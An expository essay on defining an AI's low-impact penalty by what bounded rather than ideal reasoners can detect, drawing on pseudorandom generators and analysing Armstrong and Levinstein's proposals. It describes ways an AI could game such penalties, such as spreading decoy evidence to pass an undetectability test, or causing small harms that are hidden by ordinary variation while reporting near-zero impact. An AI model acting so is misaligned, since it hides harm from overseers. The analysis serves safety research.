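# Defining an agent's unpredictable effects relative to bounded rather than ideal reasoners

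## Ideal reasoners, bounded reasoners and pseudorandomness

An agent changes far more of the world than anyone can trace. Some proposals for safe AI therefore excuse an agent for effects that nobody can predict, such as the changes its movements make to the weather weeks later. Such a proposal has to specify who is doing the predicting. An *ideal reasoner* instantly draws every consequence of its evidence, though it still lacks whatever it has not observed. A *bounded reasoner* has the same evidence but only a stated number of computing steps. The two can disagree completely about which effects were predictable. Cryptographers and complexity theorists, who study how much computation a task needs, have been measuring this disagreement since the early 1980s. They work on codes and random numbers, and few people have applied their definitions to agents, so the applications below go a step beyond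 the mathematics.

Suppose an agent types a number into a machine. The machine repeatedly applies a scrambling rule to the number for ten years, then opens a valve in another country if the result is odd. Both the rule and the number are public. Suppose also that the rule has no shortcut, that intermediate results give no hint of the final one, and that no computer can run the steps faster than the machine does. An ideal reasoner knows whether the valve will open as soon as it knows the number, but an engineer with a week to work on the problem can only guess. Whether the agent *foreseeably* opened the valve therefore depends on whether foreseeability is defined relative to the ideal reasoner or the engineer.

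### Missing information and missing computation

Suppose the machine also contains a die, which it rolls in the fifth year, adding the result to the number. If nothing observable beforehand determines the roll, even an ideal reasoner can only assign probabilities to the result, because reasoning can't supply the missing information. Unpredictability can therefore come from missing information or from insufficient computation, but only missing information limits an ideal reasoner.

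Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, uses a coin-flipping game to distinguish lack of information from lack of computing power. Alice flips a fair coin and Bob guesses how it will land. If Bob must guess before the flip, he wins half the time. If he may guess while the coin is in the air, its motion already determines the result in principle, but he has no accurate measurements and still wins half the time. If he also has instruments that precisely record the motion and the surroundings, he has the information but cannot process it before the coin lands, so his odds are unchanged. His odds improve only if the instruments feed a computer that solves the equations of motion in time. Goldreich concludes that the randomness of an event is relative to the observer's information and computing resources. Older theories of randomness do not account for computing time. In Claude Shannon's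 information theory, randomness is missing information, and in Andrei Kolmogorov's theory, it is the lack of any short description, however long it takes to reconstruct the object from that description.

In a deterministic world, the outcome of an action is y = F(s, a), where s is the state of the world before the action, a is the action and F is the rule by which the world runs. An ideal reasoner who knows s, a and F gives the true outcome probability 1 and every other outcome probability 0. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by a few fixed rules. An observer without computational limits simulates the grid, while a limited one has to look for patterns in it. So in a fully known deterministic world, a criterion that excuses whatever an ideal reasoner cannot predict excuses nothing,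 and the agent is responsible for every storm as well as for the valve.

An ideal reasoner with incomplete knowledge of a deterministic world is no more uncertain about the world's future than about its current state. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no answers that a reasoner still lacks, and applying a function to something uncertain cannot increase its entropy. Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues (1999), in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function*, call this a fundamental law of information theory. An ideal reasoner who knows everything about the world except 128 bits of its state therefore has at most 128 bits of uncertainty about its entire future, even if a full record of that future would take trillions of bits. To a bounded reasoner, the same future may look like trillions of independent coin flips.

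### Tests and distances

Impact is a comparison. It sets the world in which the agent acts against a *baseline*, usually a world in which the agent is off or does nothing. Let P be the probability distribution of outcomes if the agent acts, and Q the distribution under the baseline. A *test* D sees one outcome, drawn from P or from Q, and answers "yes" or "no" (cryptographers say "distinguisher"). Its *advantage* is the difference between its rates of answering "yes":

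Adv(D) = | Pr[D(x) = yes, x from P] − Pr[D(x) = yes, x from Q] |

A test that always answers "yes" has advantage 0, and so does one that answers by tossing a coin. A test that answers "yes" on every outcome from P and on none from Q has advantage 1.

The *statistical distance* between P and Q is the largest advantage that any test can have when computation is free:

Δ(P, Q) = ½ Σᵥ |P(v) − Q(v)| = max over sets S of (P(S) − Q(S))

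The two expressions agree because the best set S contains exactly the outcomes v that are more likely under P than under Q, and the best test answers "yes" on that set. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the distance is 0.1. Haitner (2011), in lectures also titled *Pseudorandom Generators*, states that this sum equals the best advantage of any algorithm, however long it takes to run. If an outcome is a string of 256 bits, the best test may need to compare P(v) with Q(v) for any of 2²⁵⁶ strings, and nothing guarantees that it can do so quickly.

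Putting a clock on the test gives the *bounded distance*:

Δₜ(P, Q) = the largest Adv(D) over tests D that run within t steps

The bounded distance never decreases as t grows, and it never exceeds Δ(P, Q). Defining an agent's impact by bounded distance requires choosing t, and an effect that counts as nothing at one value of t may count as large at another.

Most of the theory sets no fixed numerical limits on a test's running time or advantage. It uses a family of problems indexed by a size k and allows every test whose running time is at most some polynomial in k, such as k³. Each test's advantage must be *negligible*, which means that it eventually falls below 1/p(k) for every positive polynomial p. This convention makes the theorems clean, but they guarantee nothing at any particular size, since "eventually" may begin at k = 100 or at k = 10⁹. A criterion for a real agent would need the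 fixed-size version, which Lynn's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* defines by requiring that no test running in t steps has advantage ε or more.

### One-way functions, generators and keyed functions

A *one-way function* is easy to compute and infeasible to invert on typical outputs. In symbols, a polynomial-time algorithm computes f(x) from x, and for every polynomial-time algorithm A the probability

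Pr[A(f(x)) is some x′ with f(x′) = f(x)]

is negligible when x is a random n-bit string. Håstad and colleagues list multiplication among the conjectured examples: anyone can multiply two large random primes, and recovering them from the product seems hard. The demand concerns typical outputs, so a function that is hard to invert only on a few rare ones does not qualify. It also concerns the input as a whole. Goldreich points out that if f is one-way, then so is the function that takes a pair (x, r) and returns (f(x), r), although it gives away half of its input in plain sight. An agent's effect could be like that, infeasible to work out in full and obvious in large part.

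A *pseudorandom generator* G is a deterministic polynomial-time procedure that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of ℓ(k) bits. Its output must lie at negligible bounded distance from true randomness:

| Pr[D(G(seed)) = yes] − Pr[D(random string) = yes] | < 1/p(k)

for every polynomial-time test D, every positive polynomial p and every sufficiently large k. Strings of this kind are *pseudorandom*. The test may run far longer than the generator did, and here the generator differs from the machine with the valve. The valve defeats a forecaster because the machine works for longer than the forecaster has. A generator finishes in an instant and defeats forecasters who then work on its output for years, but only as long as the seed stays hidden, since anyone who holds the seed can rerun the generator. So it needs a little missing information, and missing computation makes that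 little go a very long way.

The requirement covers every efficient test, including ones that nobody has thought of. Older random-number generators had to pass only a standard list of checks, such as counting zeros and ones. Lynn gives the example of the linear congruential generator, which multiplies its state by a constant, adds another constant, takes the remainder after division by a prime p and outputs the last bit. It passes the traditional checks, but anyone who has seen about as many output bits as p has binary digits can efficiently recover the seed and predict everything that follows. Similarly, a few failed attempts to find a pattern in an agent's side effects would be weak evidence that no efficient test can find one.

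Goldreich's third object, the *keyed pseudorandom function*, takes a secret key s and an input x and returns a value fₛ(x). A test that can query the function at any inputs, choosing each in light of earlier answers, still cannot distinguish fₛ from a function whose values are all independent and random. A truly random function from 128-bit inputs to 128-bit outputs would need a table of 128 × 2¹²⁸ bits, far more than anyone could write down, while the key needs only 128 bits. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali's *How to Construct Random Functions* showed how to build pseudorandom functions from one-way functions. The construction in Goldreich's primer uses a generator that doubles the length of its seed. It applies the generator to the key and keeps the left half of the output if the first bit of x is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It then applies the generator to that half, chooses by the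 second bit of x, and so on. The half kept after the last bit is the value of the function.

### A generator with a 128-bit seed

Levin, who co-wrote the 1999 paper, had remarked in the 1980s, in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators*, that a generator's output cannot be random in Kolmogorov's sense, but that finding this out takes an unrealistic amount of time, such as a search through every seed. Suppose G stretches 128 bits to 256. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ strings of 256 bits, one for each seed. A test with unlimited time can try every seed and answer "yes" if one of them yields the string it was given. It always answers "yes" on outputs of G, and does so on a random string with probability at most 2¹²⁸/2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸. Its advantage is at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸, so an ideal reasoner can tell the two sources apart almost without error.

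A search limited to 2⁶⁰ seeds, about a billion billion, takes some 36 years on a computer that tries a billion seeds a second, or about two weeks on a thousand such computers. The search includes the true seed with probability 2⁶⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁸. A random string matches the output of one of the seeds tried with probability at most 2⁻¹⁹⁶. The advantage is the difference between these probabilities, about 2⁻⁶⁸, or 3 in 10²¹.

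The advantage of this search grows in proportion to the work. A thousandfold gain in speed raises it from about 2⁻⁶⁸ to about 2⁻⁵⁸, which is still negligible in practice. Håstad and colleagues measure security by the ratio of an attacker's running time to its success, and for the seed search that ratio stays near 2¹²⁸ whatever the computing budget. A criterion that treats the generator's output as random would therefore survive a great deal of progress in hardware, but it could fail if someone found a better attack than searching seeds.

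A better test than the seed search certainly exists, but no one knows an efficient way to find it. The figure 2⁻⁶⁸ is the advantage of one test, whereas the bounded distance is the maximum over all tests that use the same amount of computation, and a counting argument shows that this maximum is higher. Consider tests that pick some of the 256 positions in advance and check whether the number of ones there is even. For a random string, "even" and "odd" are equally likely. For the output of G, their probabilities generally differ a little, and the square of the difference, averaged over all 2²⁵⁶ choices of positions, equals the chance that two independently chosen seeds give the same output. That chance is at least 2⁻¹²⁸, so for some choice of positions the difference is about 2⁻⁶⁴ or more. The corresponding test has an advantage of about 2⁻⁶⁵, eight times that of the seed search, and takes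 only a few hundred steps, but a reasoner would need to have the right positions built in. Goldreich gives a stronger definition for this situation, in which the generator must also pass tests that carry a polynomial amount of ready-made advice, and Finzi and colleagues adopt it. A full description of a bounded reasoner therefore has to specify both a limit on computing steps and what the reasoner may have worked out beforehand.

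The two reasoners also learn different amounts from the same output of G. Suppose both have seen its first 192 bits. If the outputs of G are spread about as evenly as random strings, the expected number of wrong seeds that fit those bits is 2¹²⁸ × 2⁻¹⁹² = 2⁻⁶⁴, so the ideal reasoner can almost surely identify the seed and compute the other 64 bits. If G is secure, the bounded reasoner still cannot predict the 193rd bit much better than chance.

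### Predicting the next bit

Andrew Yao proved that a generator passes every efficient test exactly when no efficient predictor, given the first i bits of its output, guesses the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time. For efficient reasoners, then, telling two processes apart is equivalent to predicting. Telling them apart sounds easier, because a test needs only some flaw, anywhere in the string, while a predictor must name the next bit before seeing it. Håstad and colleagues credit the result to Yao's 1982 paper, but Reyzin reports in his course notes, *Pseudorandom Generators*, that it is not there, and that Yao seems to have found the proof later and never published it.

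One direction has a short proof. Suppose a predictor guesses some bit of the generator's output correctly with probability ½ + δ. A test can run the predictor on the earlier bits and output "yes" if the guess is right. The test outputs "yes" with probability ½ + δ on the generator's output and ½ on a random string, where no guess can do better than chance. Its advantage is therefore δ, the same as the predictor's advantage over chance.

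For the other direction, take a test T that has advantage ε on strings of m bits, and suppose that it answers "yes" more often on the generator's output than on random strings (otherwise swap its answers). Reyzin's proof, like Lynn's, goes through a chain of mixed strings:

1. For each i from 0 to m, make a string whose first i bits come from the generator and whose remaining m − i bits are fresh coin flips. Let pᵢ be the probability that T answers "yes" on it. Then p₀ belongs to a random string, pₘ belongs to the generator's output, and pₘ − p₀ = ε.

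2. That difference is the sum of the m steps pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ, so at least one step is ε/m or larger. Fix that i.

3. To predict bit i + 1 from the first i bits, flip a coin for the missing bit, fill up the rest of the string with more coin flips and run T. If T answers "yes", output the coin's value. If it answers "no", output the opposite.

4. Let u be the probability that T answers "yes" when the coin matches the true bit, and w the probability when it does not. The prediction is right with probability ½u + ½(1 − w) = ½ + (u − w)/2. The string with i true bits contains the right coin half the time, so pᵢ = (u + w)/2, while pᵢ₊₁ = u. Their difference is (u − w)/2, and the predictor succeeds with probability ½ + (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ), which is at least ½ + ε/m.

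The predictor runs T once and flips at most m coins. If it is not given the i to use, it can pick one at random and still gain ε/m on average.

Converting a test into a predictor divides the advantage by m, the number of bits. A test with advantage 0.01 on 256-bit strings yields a predictor that is right about 50.004% of the time. Conversely, if no predictor that uses roughly as much computation as the test gains more than δ on any bit, then no test has an advantage above mδ. In the asymptotic theory this loss disappears, because a negligible quantity times a polynomial is still negligible, but at a fixed size it may matter a good deal. Suppose an effect consists of a million independent yes-or-no events, each with a 50.1% chance of "yes" instead of 50%. The best forecast of any single event is right 50.1% of the time, and most people would call that unpredictable. But a test that counts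 the yeses and reports the effect when there are more than 500,500 will do so about 84% of the time when the effect is present and 16% when it is absent. Its advantage is 0.68, and counting to a million takes little computation. Under a criterion based only on forecasts of single events, the agent would be excused for an effect that a simple count can usually detect.

Repetition weakens the guarantee in a similar way. Goldreich uses the same chain of mixtures to show that if no efficient test can distinguish two processes from one sample, then none can distinguish them from any polynomial number of samples, provided that efficient procedures can generate both. The advantage on r samples can be up to r times the advantage on one. To give the same overall guarantee for an agent that acts a million times as for one that acts once, the bound on what each act reveals would have to be a million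 times stricter.

### Whether generators exist

None of this guarantees that pseudorandom generators exist. Håstad and colleagues proved the central result, that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

If G is a pseudorandom generator that stretches a k-bit seed to 2k bits, then f(x, y) = G(x), which ignores y, is a one-way function. Suppose an efficient algorithm could often invert f. We could then test a string by running the algorithm on it and checking whether G maps the returned x to that string. The check would often succeed on outputs of G, but it would succeed on a random 2k-bit string with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, since a random string has a seed with at most that probability. The test would therefore have a noticeable advantage, contradicting the assumption that G is a pseudorandom generator.

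Proving the converse took most of a decade and several teams. The proof is simplest when f is a permutation, a function that pairs every n-bit input with its own n-bit output. The generator takes two random n-bit strings, x and r, as its seed and outputs f(x), r, and one more bit, the parity of the bits of x that r selects. Because f is a permutation, the first 2n bits are perfectly random. Leonid Levin and Goldreich had shown that no efficient algorithm can guess the last bit from the others noticeably more than half the time, because such an algorithm could be used to invert f. The generator therefore turns a 2n-bit seed into 2n + 1 bits that look random. One extra bit is enough, because feeding 2n of the output bits back in as a new seed yields another, and this can be repeated a polynomial number of times. A general one-way function is harder to use because it may send many inputs to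 the same output, which leaves f(x) unevenly distributed and loses some of the randomness of x. Håstad and colleagues run many copies of f in parallel and use hash functions to even out the distribution and recover the lost randomness.

The construction is more a proof of existence than a practical method. Holenstein, in *Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions*, notes that it needs on the order of n⁸ random input bits for a one-way function on n bits. For n = 128, ignoring constants, the seed would be 2⁵⁶ bits, or about nine million gigabytes. Haitner, Reingold and Vadhan, in *Efficiency Improvements in Constructing Pseudorandom Generators from One-way Functions*, later found a simpler and more efficient construction. Working software, such as the random-number generator that Finzi and colleagues describe in the numerical library Jax, instead encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on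 with a fast cipher under a secret key, and users trust that the cipher is secure.

No proof supports that trust, because no one has proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. If P = NP, we could efficiently invert any efficiently computable function f. Given an output y, we would first ask whether some n-bit input x that begins with 0 has f(x) = y. This question is in NP, because we can check a proposed x quickly by computing f(x), so a polynomial-time algorithm would answer it. We could then fix the first bit according to the answer, ask about the second bit in the same way, and have all of x after n questions.

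Håstad and colleagues note that the reverse implication, from P ≠ NP to one-way functions, is not known to hold, because P ≠ NP guarantees only that some inputs are hard, and those might be so rare that nobody ever encounters one. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still lists getting from worst-case to average-case hardness as a central problem of the field. One-way functions require even more than average-case hardness, since whoever computes f(x) must be able to produce a hard problem together with its answer.

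Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints the string x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) states a theorem of Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass: one-way functions exist exactly when every efficient algorithm for computing Kᵗ fails on at least a small share of random strings, one that shrinks polynomially with their length. Pseudorandomness is therefore possible exactly when simple explanations are hard to recognise. *The program is still there, and searching for it obeys a conservation law* (2026) states that if one-way functions exist, some N-bit strings each have a fast generating program of only about √N bits, but no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible probability of finding such a program of even N/2 bits. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the shortest such program.

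P versus NP was still unsolved when Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) on 4 November, and Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish*, treated a solution as hypothetical on 28 November. Unproved assumptions of this kind can fail, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did that October, which Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Goldreich notes that, without any such assumption, some pairs of processes are provably far apart in statistical distance even though no efficient test can distinguish them. However, at least one process in each of those pairs is infeasible to run. The conjecture is needed for outcomes that a fast process, such as an ordinary machine, can produce.

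## Low impact defined as an undetectable difference

An AI told to filter the spam out of one account could succeed by shutting down the internet. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give this as an example of a goal that is harmless in a weak system and dangerous in a powerful one. Listing everything that a powerful AI must leave alone would be a long job with no obvious end, so they propose to penalise the AI for changing the world at all. It maximises

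U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how much impact matters relative to the task. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that no success at the task can pay for an enormous impact.

Choosing μ is hard. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next one might make the AI dangerous, skipping any setting where it is both useful and safe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight in a related method with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur, but no choice of weight helps if R measures the wrong thing.

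Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the AI never turns on. To give that world a definite probability, they send the start signal through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks it. P(A | X) is the probability of an outcome A if the AI runs, and P(A | ¬X) is its probability under the baseline. The AI sits in a sealed room to stop people noticing whether it is running, so that any visible difference between the two worlds comes from its decisions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes similar baselines, in which the agent takes no action, as common in later work on side effects.

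Particles always end up in different places in the two worlds, and the differences compound with time. Most of these differences don't matter, such as whether the president's atoms sit slightly to the left, but some grow into large events. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who chooses Alice over Bob partly because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins as a result. They think this should still count as low impact, because many other trivial things could have swung such a close election. They therefore look for changes that someone could have predicted from X. But a reasoner who knew every other ballot and every detail of the voter's brain could have predicted Alice's win.

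### Billions of variables

Their first measure ignores fine detail. It describes a world by a long list V of chosen quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same list count as the same world. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of entries, so that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. They concede that an AI already in control of the world could set every entry to its expected value, so the penalty has to stop it before then. One version of the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any complete list v:

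R = maxᵥ | P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X) |

This formula can miss easily detected changes, and the problem worsens as the number of entries grows. Suppose the list has 1,000 yes-or-no entries, and that without the AI all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations are equally likely. The AI forces the first entry to be "yes" and leaves the rest alone. No single combination changes in probability by more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so R is practically zero, even though checking the first entry is a test with advantage ½. Taking the maximum over sets of combinations, as the statistical distance does, removes the problem. Armstrong and Levinstein present the formula only as one that could work, and mention softer versions.

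The AI estimates the two probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the billions of quantities. A footnote in the paper treats the AI's limitations as an advantage. If the AI cannot predict A, perhaps because A is chaotic, its estimates of P(A | X) and P(A | ¬X) will probably be close together. The penalty then mostly excludes inadvertent effects but still includes the effects that the AI plans. Under this standard, an effect counts as unpredictable when the AI itself cannot predict it.

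In his 2012 post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong had already specified that the AI should estimate each probability first and then subtract. If it estimated the difference directly, it might report a large one because it knew that switching the AI on would change where a hurricane struck, even if it had no idea where that would be.

The machine that scrambles a number for ten years and then opens a valve if the result is odd makes the two orders easy to compare. Suppose that the AI, if it runs, changes the number from 16 to 17. It cannot work out the result for either, so it gives the valve a 50% chance of opening in both worlds. Subtracting these estimates gives 0. But the AI also knows that the true answers are either the same or opposite, and if it considers these equally likely, the expected size of the true difference is ½. Write D for the difference that an ideal reasoner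 would find, and E′ for an average under the AI's own beliefs. Then

| E′(D) | ≤ E′( |D| )

because positive and negative values of D can cancel on the left but not on the right.

Commenters on the post argued about the same point. One objected that the butterfly effect would spread even from a sterilised box, since switching a few transistors eventually changes everything. Another replied that the penalty depends on the AI's current beliefs, and that moving some electrons would hardly change its beliefs about any particular event. The first commenter is right about |D|, and the second is right about E′(D).

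### What an unbounded reasoner could detect

Armstrong and Levinstein introduce their other main measure with the example of a person who may or may not have lived in nineteenth-century London. If nobody today could tell from all the surviving evidence whether this person existed, the person's impact was surely low. An AI could likewise aim to leave a future in which nobody can tell whether it ever ran.

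The hypothetical investigator is a stronger version of the AI. Armstrong introduced the idea in his 2013 post *Reduced impact AI*. The AI reasons with a bounded probability estimator P′, and P is the same estimator with almost unlimited time and storage. P′ cannot look up P's answers, but it can estimate them, much as a student can estimate how well a professor would do in an exam. The evidence is a slice of the future, for instance everything that exists 50 years from now. With b for the background information from before the start signal and g for an event in the slice, the penalty is

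R = E′( | P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b) | )

The AI imagines P computing the probability of g with and without the AI, takes the size of the difference, and averages over what it thinks P would find and over the futures it thinks likely. The result, R, is the right-hand side of the inequality above, with P as an ideal reasoner, and the goal is R = 0. The paper therefore contains two standards. Effects the AI can't predict don't count when it compares its own estimates over the billions of variables, but they can count when it tries to be undetectable, because it then has to consider what a reasoner without its limits would see.

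Armstrong and Levinstein worry that the second standard is too strict. With access to the whole slice, P might always detect the AI, however little the AI did. The 2013 post explains that in a deterministic universe, only noise in the data keeps P from reconstructing the past perfectly. The standard might therefore penalize all of the AI's available actions about equally.

Their repair is to give P only part of the data. An AI that has rebuilt the world leaves traces everywhere, and a small random sample will reveal it. An AI that has done very little leaves few traces, and P has to look at nearly everything. If gᵖ is a random sample containing a proportion ρ of the data, the new measure is the smallest ρ for which

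E′( P(gᵖ | X, b) / P(gᵖ | ¬X, b) ) > 10

or for which the expected value of the inverse ratio exceeds 10. The figure of 10 is arbitrary, as they admit. If one item of data in every thousand bears an unmistakable trace of the AI, P needs about a thousand items on average to find one. If the only trace is one item in a trillion, it needs about a trillion.

The penalty in u − μR rewards an AI for being conspicuous, because R is close to 0 for a blatant AI and close to 1 for a discreet one. With μ = 10, cutting R from 0.9 to 0.001 adds about 9 to the AI's score, while the task itself adds at most 1. Replacing R with 1/R would reverse the incentive and restore a penalty with no upper limit.

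The idea of defining low impact as an undetectable difference came from a comparison between an AI and a trivial program. Armstrong (2014), in *Reduced impact in practice*, credits it to discussions with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI risk researcher. A paperclip-making AI runs in one shielded room, and a trivial program that computes digits of the number e runs in another. The AI counts as low-impact if a superintelligence sampling the universe 50 years later would need as much data to tell whether the AI had run as to tell whether the trivial program had. Armstrong also found that the AI could cheat by spreading paperclips across the universe along with the news that the trivial program had run, which would make both equally easy to detect.

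The expected ratio is fragile too. A one-in-a-million chance of finding evidence that favours X by twenty million to one is enough to push the average above 10, even though the sample would almost never reveal anything. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes Yudkowsky's alarm at a proposed impact penalty whose denominator could come close to zero. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties.

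A perfectly undetectable AI would also be useless. To make it useful, Armstrong and Levinstein exempt one output channel by adding its message O to the information on both sides of the comparison. In the 2013 post, the message is a set of coordinates for aiming a laser at a comet. In the scenario where the AI never started, random fluctuations in a gas produce the same message, which is extremely unlikely but not impossible. Given the coordinates, the rest of the future should contain no further evidence that the AI ran. This blocks other routes of influence but does not make the message itself safe.

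### A random file and a pseudorandom one

The two standards give very different results for a simple change. Suppose a noisy circuit has filled a file with a million random bits. If the AI runs, it overwrites the file with the output of a secure pseudorandom generator. The generator's 128-bit seed comes from the same circuit and is automatically destroyed before the AI or anyone else can read it. Nothing else changes. Armstrong and Levinstein do not discuss pseudorandomness, so applying their measures to this file extends their work.

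An ideal reasoner, who can try every seed, can easily detect the change, even from a small sample of the data. Suppose the generator's outputs are spread about as evenly as random strings, and P sees m bits of the file. If the AI ran, the true seed fits those bits, along with about 2¹²⁸⁻ᵐ wrong ones, and the expected ratio is about 1 + 2ᵐ⁻¹²⁸. This is 9 for 131 bits and 17 for 132. So P needs 132 bits out of a million, or 0.013% of the file, about as much as it would need if one item in every 132 carried the AI's signature. The number of bits needed depends only on the length of the seed, so a longer file would make the AI even easier to detect. The AI can foresee this without being able to break the generator, since the argument only counts seeds.

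By its own estimates, the AI has changed nothing, because it gives every bit of the file a 50% chance of being 1 in both worlds and knows of no quickly checkable pattern that would be more common in one world than in the other. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a 2026 proposal for pricing the risks of agents' actions, is closer to the ideal standard. Under its definition, an action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for a designated part of the outside world, such as a ledger or a database, and the agent cannot undo the change cheaply and quickly. The definition does not limit the computation needed to notice the change, so overwriting the file would count if the file were in the designated part.

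There is a good argument for siding with the bounded reasoner here. Suppose a hospital uses the file to assign patients to two treatments. If the pseudorandom file led to noticeably more deaths than a random one, then simulating the hospital and counting the deaths would be an efficient test of the generator, and a secure generator passes every efficient test. The same goes for anything else that people or machines do with the file. If they produce an event g from it by a process that a computer can simulate within t steps, then

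| P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b) | ≤ Δₜ

where Δₜ is the bounded distance between a pseudorandom file and a random one. Individual patients may fare differently, because another file gives other assignments. But no rate, total or tendency that an efficient process can bring about will change noticeably. The ideal reasoner detects a difference that cannot make a noticeable difference to anyone with fewer than t steps to spend.

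### The penalty as a bounded distance

The argument suggests replacing Armstrong and Levinstein's R with

Rₜ = Δₜ( P(· | X, b), P(· | ¬X, b) )

This is the bounded distance between the world with the AI and the world without it. Unlike the sampling measure, it rises with detectability, so it can be used directly as R in U = u − μR. The outcomes must exclude the AI and its room, because otherwise a test could distinguish the two worlds by checking the room. The limit t should cover all the computation that people and machines might apply to the effects, which is a great deal for a slice 50 years away.

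A low Rₜ is hard to certify because failed tests are only weak evidence that no better test exists. For the file, confidence depends on the unproved assumption that the generator is secure, and nobody has a comparable basis for confidence about a river or an economy.

The bounded distance also measures how reliably a test can detect a change, not how large the change is. If the AI paints one park bench pink, a test that looks at the bench has an advantage close to 1, and a test for human extinction can do no better. The sampling idea can restore some sense of scale if we measure a change by the smallest share of the future's data that a t-step test needs to reach an advantage of, say, 0.9. Detecting the pink bench then requires a large share of the data, while detecting a takeover requires very little. No share is enough to reveal the pseudorandom file, as long as the generator is secure.

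Even with limits on the reasoner's computation, this version would measure how widespread the traces are, regardless of whether they are good or bad. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen.

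### Poison with unknown victims

On Arbital, Yudkowsky objects to any rule that counts only foreseeable effects. He suspects that such a rule confuses what is known about the world with what happens in it, even though it sounds right to penalise a planned lightning strike and excuse a distant hurricane. The same rule could excuse releasing poison into the environment as long as nobody knew who would be hurt.

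Suppose 8,000 people die in a normal year in a city of a million. An AI releases a poison that will kill 1,000 more, and nobody can predict which 1,000. Each person's risk of dying that year rises from 0.8% to 0.9%, so the forecast for any one resident hardly changes.

But a test can count all the deaths, just as it could count the million slightly biased yes-or-no events. If deaths are independent, the yearly total typically varies by about 90 around its average. A test that answers "yes" when more than 8,500 people die will be wrong less than once in ten million years, with or without the poison. Real death rates vary more because of epidemics and hard winters, but even if the typical variation were 300, the same test would have an advantage of about 0.9. Counting to 9,000 takes almost no computation, and the AI can predict the rise before it acts. The poison therefore has a large foreseeable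 effect under bounded distance, even though nobody can predict which people it will kill.

The reply is weaker for smaller doses. If the poison kills 10 people, the best test based on the yearly total has an advantage of only about 0.045, even in the city with independent deaths. Ordinary variation hides the effect, but the AI still knows that it will kill 10 people. If a hundred AIs did the same in a hundred such cities, a test based on the combined total would have an advantage of about 0.42, yet each AI could still report that it had done almost nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that a series of low-impact AIs might have a large impact together. As what they call a patch, they suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others.

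Another of their measures deals with the small dose better. It takes a large family 𝒰 of utility functions, each of which scores worlds by something that people might care about, and a large set ℱ of facts about the world. The penalty is the largest difference that learning X makes to any expected score, given any selection S of the facts:

R = max | E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X) |, over all u′ in 𝒰 and S in ℱ

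If one of the functions counts deaths, 10 expected deaths add 10 to the difference, however noisy the yearly total is. If a hundred AIs each cause 10 expected deaths, their penalties add up to 1,000. The drawback is that someone has to choose the family of functions and their scales, which brings back some of the work of specifying what matters.

### The same number of deaths, different people

Now suppose that 8,000 people die whether or not the AI acts, but that its action changes which people die. If each resident's risk is 0.8% in both worlds as far as any bounded reasoner can tell, and the deaths show no other pattern, the bounded distance is close to 0. An ideal reasoner with complete information, however, could name the people who die because the AI acted.

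Ordinary acts have effects of this kind all the time. In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that lifting a finger can disturb the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born and history changes. They do not want an AI to weigh such effects, and say that when people talk informally about side effects, they usually mean effects that can be predicted to some extent. They add that this is a general problem in moral philosophy, and refer to the philosopher Hilary Greaves.

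Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*. James Lenman argued in 2000 that the foreseeable consequences of an act are a tiny part of all its consequences, so if the rightness of an act depended on all of them, we would have practically no idea which acts are right. Greaves replied in 2016 that cluelessness is harmless in the many cases where nothing suggests that the unforeseeable effects favour one act over another. In those cases, every story in which lifting a finger leads to a disaster has an equally likely counterpart in which keeping still does, and the two cancel in expectation. She considers it more serious when there are real but conflicting reasons to expect the long-run effects to be good or bad, and no symmetry cancels them.

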